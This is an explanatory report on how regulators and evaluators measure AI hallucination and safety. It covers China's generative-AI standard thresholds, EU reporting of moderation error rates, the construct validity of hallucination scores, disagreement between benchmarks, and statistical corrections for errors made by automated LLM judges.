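| People check answers for the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of them |
| Software checks answers for the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of them |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

With the smallest samples, a model could give 100 risky answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It could also answer up to 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse up to 15 of the 300 it should answer.

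The 90% mark applies to what the model itself writes, before any other processing. A separate filter that blocks bad answers would protect users but not improve the score, so the score may understate the safety of a service with a good filter.

The software in the second test can use keywords or a classification model, so it is an automated judge. The same 90% mark applies whether people or software do the checking, but for training data, at least 96% of a sample must pass when people check it and at least 98% when software does.

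The standard has no numerical pass mark for accuracy. Providers must take technical measures to reduce errors, and an assessor checks the technical documents for those measures, but nobody has to measure whether they work.

False content affects the 90% score only in limited ways, so an official would be mistaken to read "over 90% compliant" as "over 90% accurate". One of the 31 risks is "false and harmful information". Another, which applies only to sensitive services, is content "grossly inconsistent" with common scientific knowledge or mainstream opinion. The question bank needs only 20 questions on that second risk. In a bank of 2,000, a medical chatbot could get all 20 badly wrong and lose only one percentage point.

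The 90% mark appears in the main text of the standard, but the sample sizes and the marks for refusals appear only in an appendix "for reference", so a provider may have some freedom to test differently. Under the main text's more general rule on refusals, the model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or designed to produce illegal content, and answer all others.

Providers, government departments and outside evaluators can all use the standard to run the tests. Under the appendix, a model that falls short of any one of the required marks fails the output assessment. A failure could delay or block a company's registration, but it is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply the standard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the US research group that published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given the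 fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

### Error rates in regular reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish reports on how they moderate content. If a platform moderates with software, Article 15 requires its report to include indicators of the software's accuracy and possible error rate. Most platforms report once a year. The largest, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report twice a year and give the accuracy indicators separately for each official EU language.

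The Act does not define an error or set a maximum error rate, and the definition can change the result dramatically. Suppose a platform's software removes 100,000 posts. Users appeal against 4,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 1,000 posts. Separately, trained reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 removals and find that 80 were wrong. The platform could calculate its error rate in at least three ways:

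- 1%, if it divides the restored posts by all removals;
- 25%, if it divides the restored posts by the appeals;
- 8%, if it uses the reviewers' sample.

The 1% figure counts every removal that nobody appealed as correct, but many users may not know they can appeal, or may not bother. The 25% figure has the opposite problem, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform made a mistake. The random sample gives the best estimate of how many removals were wrong, if the reviewers are reliable.

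None of the three figures includes harmful posts that the software failed to remove. Reviewers would have to check a sample of the posts that stayed online to estimate how many it missed. A platform could have a low error rate for removals because its software acts only in obvious cases and misses most of the harmful content.

Platforms calculate these figures themselves. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms, which must also pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Fines for breaching the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but neither a high reported error rate nor an unusual definition of error is in itself a breach.

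### Approval on the strength of a score

The health authority that accepts note-writing software with a hallucination rate below 2% is an invented example. No regulator in the real cases approved a system mainly because of its hallucination or quality score. Texas and the FTC challenged products that were already on sale. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report, not to seek approval, and the AI Act does not yet require suppliers to declare accuracy.

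China's standard comes closest, because a model that scores below 90% fails. But to comply, the provider must also meet requirements on matters such as training data, personal information, security and user complaints.

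## Whether the scores measure what regulators care about

A health authority that limits hallucinations in clinical notes wants notes that doctors can safely rely on. Whether a low hallucination rate is evidence that the notes are safe to rely on is a question of construct validity. Psychologists developed the concept to judge tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety.

### Construct validity

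Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to defend a test when there is no perfect standard to compare it with. They imagined a test that scores students by how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. To find out which, researchers would look for other evidence. If high scorers also seem tense to their friends, but their scores are unrelated to their career goals, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

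Cronbach and Meehl argue that researchers validate a conclusion drawn from a test score, not the test itself. The same hallucination rate may therefore support one claim and not another. They also put the burden of proof on the test, so until someone supplies the evidence, users can treat a score as a reason to investigate further but not as the basis for a final decision.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick described two main ways a test can fail. It can miss important parts of what it is meant to measure, or it can also measure something irrelevant, as when a science exam written in difficult prose partly measures reading ability. Messick also treated the consequences of using a test as part of its validity, but bad consequences count against the test only if they come from a flaw in the measurement. If an accurate test keeps unsafe software out of clinics, the supplier's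 lost sales don't make the test invalid.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to computing. One of its examples is software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Many versions use the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they need. But Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Software like this can predict costs well and still be bad at identifying who needs help.

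For a hallucination score, the three works suggest five questions:

- Does the score cover the whole property that the regulator cares about?
- Does it also pick up something else, such as writing style?
- Does it agree with other measures of the same property?
- Does it predict harm when people use the system?
- What follows from using the score to make decisions?

Developers of AI tests often leave open whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Many were presented as measures of abstract properties with vague or disputed definitions, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In *ECBD* (2024), Liu, Blodgett and colleagues examined three well-known benchmarks more closely and found that the creators had not justified or validated many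 design choices. Neither paper focused on hallucination, so a regulator still has to examine each hallucination score.

### What a hallucination rate leaves out

A clinical note that omits a patient's penicillin allergy can have a hallucination rate of zero. In the pilot at Davis, more notes had omissions than hallucinations, so a limit on hallucinations alone would not have covered the more common fault.

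The rate also ignores severity. Suppose one product invents a drug dose in 1 of 100 notes, while another gets the time of the next appointment wrong in 3 of 100. The second has three times the hallucination rate, but most patients would be safer with it. A separate rate for severe errors, like the one Pieces Technologies advertised, helps only if buyers know how the supplier defined "severe".

A legal citation can be real and still not support the claim it accompanies. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the tool.

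Both statements can be true. The company's promise covered its citations, which linked to real legal documents. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Their definition is closer to what a lawyer needs. A lawyer who cites a real case for something the court never decided may be in as much trouble as one who cites an invented case, and the mistake is harder to spot.

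Even this broader definition did not count incomplete answers. Two of the tools hallucinated about 17% of the time and would seem equally useful by that measure alone, but one of them, Ask Practical Law AI, also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, counts both invented sources and real sources that do not support the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives separate results for research questions:

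| Model, with web search | Cited source does not exist | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 6.4% | 51.6% |

A supplier that checked only whether the sources existed would find almost no difference between the two models. Web search also removed about four-fifths of Claude's errors of the first kind but only about two-thirds of the second.

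Tests that ask single questions miss errors that develop over a conversation. Each conversation in *HalluHard* has three rounds. According to The Decoder, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first round reappeared later, because models built on their own mistakes. Hallucination rates generally rose from round to round but fell in programming, perhaps because the questions became narrower.

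The choice of questions also affects the score. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models often declined to answer when asked about things the researchers had invented. They hallucinated far more often about obscure things that exist, such as rarely cited papers. A test that uses only invented names could therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be in specialist work.

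Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that rules such as the EU's AI Act rest on a narrow view of hallucination, and that regulators should also consider how fluent text can mislead people through ambiguity or by reinforcing bias. This is a fair criticism of the rules, but adding such harms to the hallucination rate would make it even harder to interpret. A regulator that cares about these harms would do better to assess them separately.

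### How the definition changes the rate

Two evaluators can check the same answers for "hallucination" and still measure different properties. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They had three small language models each answer 300 questions from three public datasets. A human annotator then labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from each question's short reference answer and consulting other sources if that did not settle the matter. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271.

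The researchers then had seven language models judge the same answers under different instructions. For faithfulness, the judge was told to flag any claim that the reference answer did not support, without using outside knowledge. For factual correctness, it was told to flag only claims that contradicted the reference or were false, and explicitly not to count correct extra details as hallucinations. For example, if the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris, on the Seine" breaks the first rule but not the second.

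The table shows the hallucination rates that follow from the study's error counts. The columns are the three models that wrote the answers.

| Who judged, and by which criterion | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator, factual correctness | 45% | 38% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 81% | 79% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 47% | 38% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 48% | 45% | 54% |
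| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 44% | 36% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B, factual correctness | 21% | 22% | 13% |

Under the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the human annotator had found factually correct. Changing only the instructions lowered the share of answers flagged by 40 percentage points.

Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less. Its results suggest that it often did not flag true additions even when instructed to, but the study does not establish why. A supplier using identical instructions could therefore get a rate of 54% or 99% for the same answers, depending on which of the two leading judges it chose.

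GPT-5.4's 99% is not necessarily a mistake. If a hospital wants notes that contain nothing beyond the transcript, faithfulness is the right criterion, and the hospital may need a strict judge. But it is misleading to present the 99% as the share of answers that are false.

Valjakka and colleagues checked whether the criterion itself caused the change. The factual-correctness instructions were longer and more detailed than the faithfulness instructions, so they wrote a short version of the former and a detailed version of the latter. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, changing the criterion made a detectable difference, but changing the level of detail did not. In another test, removing the extra material from answers before applying the faithfulness instructions reduced the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%.

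Even with the right criterion, a score can be wrong if the judge applies it badly. Llama-3-8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations that the annotator had found in Mistral-7B's answers. Mistral-7B had the lowest hallucination rate of the three models by Llama-3-8B's count, but the highest by the annotator's. Yet all seven judges, including Llama-3-8B, had passed a check on six simple cases testing whether they could follow the rule.

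The study has several limits. It used English questions with short reference answers, and the models that answered the questions were small. The main results rely on one person's labels, and the researchers did not record how often that person had to look beyond the reference answer. They also capped answer length, which cut off 258 of the 900 answers mid-text.

The judges agreed with the annotator less often as answers got longer. With the factual-correctness instructions, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Many clinical notes are longer than that. But a transcript contains far more information than a one-word reference answer, so fewer of the true statements in a note would be missing from the transcript. The 40-point gap probably does not carry over to clinical notes, but an authority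 would still need to know which instructions the supplier gave its judge.

### When the score picks up writing style

One way to test a score is to apply it to groups that ought to differ. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a scale of attitudes towards the church, on which churchgoers should score higher than people who never go. Similarly, a doctor's answers to medical questions should get a better hallucination score than an old chatbot's.

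Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, prepared 64 questions about medicine and voting procedures. A doctor answered the medical questions, a political consultant the others, and GPT-3.5 Turbo all of them. Software then gave each answer 12 scores, including a total hallucination score. On the medical questions, the doctor scored considerably worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

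The main reason was that the software treated a high density of factual claims as a sign of possible hallucination. The doctor averaged 14.9 on this measure, compared with 5.0 for GPT-3.5. The doctor also cited no sources, as is normal when doctors talk to patients. When the researchers asked what source he would cite if he had to, he replied, "med school". Doctors also often say that a patient might have a condition and that they will run some tests, and the software scored this as speculation.

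On the voting questions, the expert, a political consultant, did score better than GPT-3.5. The consultant had also helped write those questions, while the researchers wrote the medical ones themselves and consulted the doctor later. Norman and colleagues conclude that experts need to be involved from the start.

The study is small, with only one expert in each field, and its model was already old. It also doesn't show that earlier advice from the doctor would have fixed the score, since a measure that penalises factual claims would be a strange choice for medicine anyway. But the result is enough to reject this score as a measure of whether medical answers are true. A regulator could ask for the same check on other scores, with the supplier's judge scoring some notes written by experienced doctors and some containing deliberate errors.

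### Why hallucination tests disagree

Tests that measure the same property should rank models in roughly the same order, but current hallucination tests do not. The table compares smaller models with larger ones on four of these tests. The newest, *HalluWorld* (2026), checks models against a simulated world whose facts the researchers know, and the table uses its hardest tests.

| Test | Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
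|---|---|---|---|
| *HalluHard*, without web search | Answer difficult questions over several rounds | GPT-5-nano 85.1%, Claude Haiku 79.5% | GPT-5 71.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 60% |
| Vectara's newer leaderboard | Summarise an article | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3% | GPT-5 above 10%, Gemini 3 Pro 13.6% |
| AA-Omniscience, first version | Answer from memory or decline | MiniCPM5-1B 1% | GPT-5 81%, Gemini 3 Pro 88% |
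| *HalluWorld*, hardest tests | Answer questions about a simulated world | o3-mini 17.0% | GPT-5.5 17.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 17.8% |

Larger models do better on *HalluHard*, worse on the next two tests and about the same on *HalluWorld*. GPT-5's published rates alone range from above 10% to 81%.

The tasks explain much of this. *HalluHard* tests specialised subjects, so knowing more helps. On Vectara's leaderboard, the article supplies the facts, so a model that adds its own knowledge can only do worse. On AA-Omniscience, even a model that knows little can do well by declining to answer.

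Rankings can also change within a single test. On *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a lower hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5 without web search (53.8% against 60%) but a higher one with it (38.2% against about 30%). On the hardest part of *HalluWorld*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both in thinking mode, had similar averages (17.1% and 17.9%), but Claude's rate was twice GPT-5.5's in one set of tests (50% against 25%) and about half of it in another (8.8% against 17.5%).

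These tests can disagree without any of them being invalid. Cronbach and Meehl write that when two tests fail to agree as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the assumption that they measure the same construct. Here the assumption is wrong, because staying faithful to an article, knowing obscure facts and admitting ignorance are different abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

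The disagreement would be more worrying if two tests used the same definition, similar tasks and the same models, because at least one of them would then probably be measuring something its designers had not intended. It is also a problem if a supplier uses a rate from one test to support a claim about a different ability. A low rate on Vectara's leaderboard is relevant to software that summarises consultations, but is weak evidence about a chatbot that answers patients' questions from memory.

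The developer of a test decides which abilities it measures, and some developers also sell models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that a Google model leads Google's factuality benchmark. A buyer would have more reason to trust that ranking if an independent test using the same definition of factuality gave a similar one, although the Google model's lead is not evidence of cheating.

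Agreement between scores can also be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a new measure with others that haven't been properly validated can create a false sense of security. Scores that predict crime from arrest records will tend to agree with one another, even though they all miss crimes that led to no arrest. Two automated judges that flag every harmless addition could agree almost perfectly and both miscount the false answers.

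### Whether the rate predicts harm

A supplier might show that its software has a hallucination rate of about 1.4% on two successive batches of consultations. This shows that the rate on one batch predicts the rate on the next. Predictive validity, as Jacobs and Wallach define it, is more demanding, because the measurement must predict relevant things that are not part of it. For clinical notes, these could include errors that remain after a doctor has signed the note, or wrong prescriptions that result from those errors.

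The harm a hallucination does depends partly on whether the reader notices it. A doctor will probably notice if a note gives a patient the wrong sex but may miss an invented detail in the family history, although each counts as one hallucination. Software that hallucinates less could do more harm if the remaining hallucinations are harder to spot or if doctors stop checking.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents a ten-item questionnaire for users to rate chatbots. It was tested on 193 people, who questioned chatbots in sessions designed to provoke hallucinations. They rated the chatbots lower for verifiable sources and honest presentation than for factual accuracy. This suggests that users find it hard to check what they read, which an ordinary hallucination rate would not measure.

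The questionnaire measures how reliable a chatbot's answers seemed, and nobody checked whether they were true. A chatbot that gives false but convincing answers might therefore score well. Müller and colleagues say they have not yet compared the questionnaire's results with any objective measure of hallucination.

A health authority could test directly whether a lower hallucination rate leads to fewer harmful errors in signed notes. It could run two versions of the note-writing software in similar clinics, one with half the hallucination rate of the other, and have independent doctors compare the signed notes with recordings of the consultations. If the version with the lower rate left just as many harmful errors, the rate would be a poor basis for approval.

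The authority would also have to consider who bears the consequences of its decision. Suppose the software makes few errors overall but many with patients who have strong accents, and the test included hardly any such patients. The average error rate would be below 2%, the authority would approve the software, and those patients would get worse notes. By Messick's standard, this harm counts against the validity of the score because it comes from a gap in the test.

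### When a narrow score is enough

A supplier could reply that nobody expects one number to cover everything. A score that measures only unsupported sentences can be valid for a claim about unsupported sentences. Stanford HAI makes a similar distinction between things researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, and abstract ones, such as intelligence. Accurate arithmetic is good evidence that people can use a model as a calculator, but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

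A narrow score can be used as evidence of compliance if the requirement is equally narrow. Suppose a hospital's contract says that the transcript must support at least 98% of the sentences in the notes, as judged by two clinicians. A well-run test of exactly that would show whether the supplier had kept to the contract, but not whether the hospital had chosen a sensible requirement.

The same applies to advertising, as long as customers understand the claim as narrowly as the supplier does. A company can test the claim "Every citation links to a real document." But advertising a tool as "hallucination-free" encourages lawyers to believe that they can rely on its answers, and a test of the links cannot show that they can.

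The EU's AI Act will require suppliers to declare an accuracy level, and that level must be "appropriate". A narrow score can meet the duty to declare if the supplier describes the metric properly, but whether the level is appropriate depends on what the system is for. For software that writes clinical notes, the supplier would need to show more than a low rate of unsupported sentences. It would also need evidence about omissions, the severity of errors and the kinds of patients that clinics actually see.

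Liu and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators state which systems the benchmark is for, who should use the results and how to interpret them. If a supplier designed its test to compare versions of the software during development, the authority would learn from such a statement that the test was not meant to support approval.

A narrow score can still be enough to reject a product. If the judge has applied the right definition correctly, a high rate of unsupported statements can show that the notes are unsafe, whatever their other qualities. A low rate rules out only one way the notes could be unsafe.

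## Errors of the automated judge and how to correct for them

Even if the supplier of note-writing software and the health authority agree on what counts as a hallucination, the supplier's judge will sometimes apply the definition wrongly. If the authority knows how often that happens, it can estimate the true hallucination rate from the reported one.

### Misses and false alarms

A judge can miss a hallucination or flag a clean output. To measure how often it makes each error, evaluators run it on outputs that people have already labelled and count the results in a confusion matrix. The matrix below is for FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues tested on FaithBench, excluding the summaries in the "benign" and "questionable" groups.

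| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found a hallucination | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| People found none | 27 | 176 | 203 |

The judge's sensitivity is 322 ÷ 396, or 81%, and its specificity is 176 ÷ 203, or 87%. The average of the two, 84%, is its balanced accuracy. A coin flip and a judge that passes everything both have a balanced accuracy of 50%. But if 98% of outputs were clean, the judge that passes everything would have an ordinary accuracy of 98%, even though it would not find a single hallucination.

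Misses lower the reported hallucination rate, and false alarms raise it. FaithJudge flagged 58% of these 599 summaries, while people found hallucinations in 66%, so misses outnumbered false alarms. When most outputs are clean, false alarms outnumber misses. If 20 of 1,000 summaries contained hallucinations, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 16 of those 20 and about 130 of the 980 clean ones. The reported rate would be about 15%, while the true rate would be 2%.

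### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The same reasoning works in reverse. The flagged outputs consist of real hallucinations that the judge caught and clean outputs that it wrongly flagged:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

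Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags clean and hallucinated outputs at the same rate, which leaves the formula undefined. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge does better than chance.

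For FaithJudge's counts, J is 0.68. If the judge flagged 20% of a new set of summaries, the corrected rate would be (0.20 − 0.133) ÷ 0.68, or about 10%. If it flagged 10%, the corrected rate would be about −5%. A negative rate is impossible, so unless the result is due to chance, the judge wrongly flags fewer than 13% of the clean summaries in the new set, and the specificity measured on FaithBench does not apply there.

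The corrected 10% is also uncertain because only 203 clean summaries went into the estimate of specificity. A simple 95% interval for specificity runs from 82% to 91%, which stretches the corrected rate from about 3% to 16%. (A method better suited to small samples gives about 2% to 15%.)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that also covers the uncertainty in sensitivity and in the observed rate. In a simplified version, if the judge had flagged 200 of 1,000 summaries, the corrected rate would lie between about 3% and 17%. Running the judge on a million summaries would narrow this only to about 4% to 16%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 20%, give or take 2.5 points, a range that does not contain the corrected estimate.

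Lee and colleagues simulated this mistake with a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time.

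The correction matters even more for rates as low as the supplier's 1.4%. The table shows the true rate behind an observed 1.4% for different judges.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.5% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity 60% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity 20% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 7.0% |

The authority's limit is 2%, so the software could pass or fail depending on the judge. A difference of half a percentage point in the judge's specificity can more than double the estimated true rate. To establish a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 points, people would need to check about 9,500 clean sentences, and in doing so they would measure the hallucination rate fairly well without the judge.

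*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a system that handled customers' transactions, which suggests that a sensitivity of 20% is realistic. In one batch, the judge reported no failures. Such a result cannot be corrected unless people check some of the outputs, because a judge reports 0% both when the system makes no errors and when the judge cannot detect them.

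### How accurate current detectors are

Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on four sets of summaries that people had labelled for hallucinations. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three detectors that assessed whole summaries. HHEM-2.1-Open is the free version of Vectara's detector, and Bespoke-MiniCheck is a larger model trained for the same task.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
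|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o, best instructions | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

The hallucination rates below 1% on Vectara's old leaderboard came from HHEM-2.1-Open, a detector that did poorly on RAGTruth even though Vectara had trained it on other examples from that dataset.

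FaithJudge scored 84% on FaithBench, whereas its underlying model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had reached at most 69% with ordinary instructions. The gain came from showing the model nine annotated summaries of the same article. The method therefore works only for articles that people have already annotated, and a supplier could not use it to check notes from new consultations. FaithJudge's balanced accuracy also fell to 77.6% when Tamber and colleagues included the benign and questionable summaries and counted them as hallucinated.

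The human labels contain mistakes too. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), annotators first worked separately and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement before the discussion was sometimes no better than chance. Afterward, it reached 0.75 for clear cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Tamber and colleagues also found some wrong labels in the dataset, so a few of the judge's 101 apparent errors may be the annotators' mistakes.

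Most of the evidence on Vectara's commercial detector comes from Vectara itself. The company's *Hallucination Detection* compares HHEM-2.3, the commercial version at the time, with the free version. The commercial version caught at least 76% of the hallucinated news summaries in RAGTruth at every article length, while the free version caught at most 38%. On meeting summaries from TofuEval, the commercial version's balanced accuracy was 78% for shorter transcripts and 86% for longer ones.

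Specificity follows from the other two figures. For meeting summaries, the commercial detector's sensitivity was 59% for shorter transcripts and 73% for longer ones, so its specificity must have been about 97% and 99%. Correcting an observed hallucination rate of 10% for those error rates would raise it to 12% or 13%, while correcting it for FaithJudge's error rates would give a result below zero.

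Newer language models can be better judges, at least on some tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs of comments that people had labelled, the judge had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. But even the best hallucination judges in the study by Valjakka and colleagues did much worse on long answers than on short ones.

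### Why error rates do not carry over

FaithBench is deliberately difficult. Bao and colleagues wanted to spend the annotators' time on hard cases, so they ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models and selected articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Most detectors then scored close to 50%. An earlier commercial version of Vectara's detector reached 55.7%, and the free version reached 51.4%. Bao and colleagues warn that the results hold only for such hard cases.

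FaithJudge's results on easier material show how much the error rates can change. Tamber and colleagues used it to check 139 answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about supplied passages, and it flagged one. A judge that wrongly flagged 13% of clean answers would have flagged about 18 even if Gemini had made no mistakes.

A supplier therefore cannot correct a rate for clinical notes using a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a published benchmark. People have to label a sample of the supplier's own notes. Even a sample from the same project may not be enough. The study of scientific reviewers applied its correction to 65,704 pairs of comments, including pairs written by two humans, but none of the 164 labelled pairs was written by two humans. The researchers describe the assumption that the error rates carry over as plausible but untested.

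### Probabilities and the cut-off

Many judges report a probability instead of a simple verdict. To check whether those probabilities are well calibrated, an evaluator sorts outputs into groups by stated probability and compares each group's average with the share of its outputs that people found to be hallucinated. Here is an invented example with 1,000 summaries:

| Stated probability of hallucination | Summaries | Average stated | Actually hallucinated | Gap |
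|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 800 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 20% to 50% | 100 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Above 50% | 100 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

A reliability diagram plots the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the actual share on the vertical axis. The points for a well-calibrated judge lie on the diagonal. In this example, the point for the lowest group lies above the diagonal, because the judge is too confident that those summaries are clean. The other two points lie below it.

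Expected calibration error summarises the diagram as one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each group:

0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 8 points

The calibration error depends partly on how the evaluator draws the groups, and a low value does not prove that the judge is useful. In the example, 170 of the 1,000 summaries are hallucinated. A judge that gave every summary a 17% probability of being hallucinated would have a calibration error of zero, but it could not distinguish the hallucinated summaries from the others.

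The evaluator has to choose a cut-off to turn probabilities into a hallucination rate. In the example, the true rate is 17%, but counting summaries above 50% gives 10%, and counting those above 20% gives 20%. Averaging the stated probabilities gives 17% here, but only because the errors in the three groups happen to cancel.

A cut-off of 50% makes sense if the judge's probabilities are well calibrated and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. If missing a hallucination in a clinical note is nine times as bad as checking a clean sentence, the judge should flag every sentence with more than a 10% probability of being hallucinated. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so an evaluator who changes it has to measure both again.

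Low scores on Vectara's scale mean hallucination. With a cut-off of 0.5, the free detector passed more than half of the hallucinated news summaries from RAGTruth, whose median score was at least 0.64 at every article length. The commercial version gave them a median score of at most 0.063.

Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* gives both average scores and hallucination rates for the two models. R1's summaries averaged 0.82 and V3's averaged 0.92. If the scores were well-calibrated probabilities, about 18% of R1's summaries and 8% of V3's would be hallucinated. Counting the summaries that scored below the cut-off gave 14.3% and 3.9%. Without human labels for a random sample, nobody can say which pair of figures is more accurate.

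### Biases that do not average out

Scoring more outputs does not remove a judge's biases. For example, a language model may be lenient towards its own outputs or those of models from the same company. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge their own responses and one another's. The table shows how many of 511 responses each judge flagged.

| Model that wrote the responses | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
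|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The judges showed little sign of favouring their own responses. Gemini flagged slightly more of its own responses than of o3-mini's, and Llama flagged its own the most. But the judges differed greatly in strictness. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 6%, 10% or 14%, depending on the judge.

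Vectara's results faintly suggest that GPT-4o, used as a judge, is biased towards OpenAI models. The company paired GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges and averaged each pair's verdicts. The pair without GPT-4o gave OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o their highest hallucination rates, 1.39% and 1.89%. The two pairs with GPT-4o gave rates about 0.4 percentage points lower on average, compared with a gap of only about 0.2 points for the DeepSeek models. With roughly 1,000 articles, each gap amounts to a few summaries and could be due to chance.

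Longer source texts can make the judge more or less sensitive. On interview summaries from TofuEval, the free detector's sensitivity fell from 53% for shorter transcripts to 33% for longer ones, but on meeting summaries it rose from 35% to 67%. A supplier that measured its judge only on short consultations would not know whether the judge was better or worse on long ones.

Language is another possible source of bias. Vectara's free detector supports only English, while its commercial detector, HHEM-2.3, supports 11 languages. But the company compared them on English datasets, so the results do not show whether HHEM-2.3 is equally accurate in the other ten. If a judge misses more hallucinations in Spanish notes than in English ones, the software will appear safer for Spanish-speaking patients than it is.

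Judges can also detect some kinds of hallucination better than others. In Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, five people checked 50 pairs of summaries, each with one by R1 and one by V3. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries, but 33 of those were benign, such as adding that a film was animated. They found hallucinations in 19 of V3's, 7 of them benign.

Vectara's detector agreed with the human reviewers on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. A language model with simple instructions agreed with them on only 14% of R1's and 63% of V3's, because it did not flag most benign additions. A judge's error rate can therefore depend heavily on which system it is judging. These percentages do not describe typical summaries, however, since Vectara chose pairs in which its detector had flagged one summary and passed the other.

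### When the judge changes

A supplier may use a judge that another company runs and updates. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how such updates affect scores by giving the same chatbot answers and summaries to different versions of a judge. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised eight of the nine average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of 0.07 would be 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 5, more than the median improvement of 0.28 in the papers Anand examined that used that scale.

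Changing the instructions had a larger effect. Li told the original judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. The average overall score for summaries fell by 0.23, and only 26% of the summaries kept the same score.

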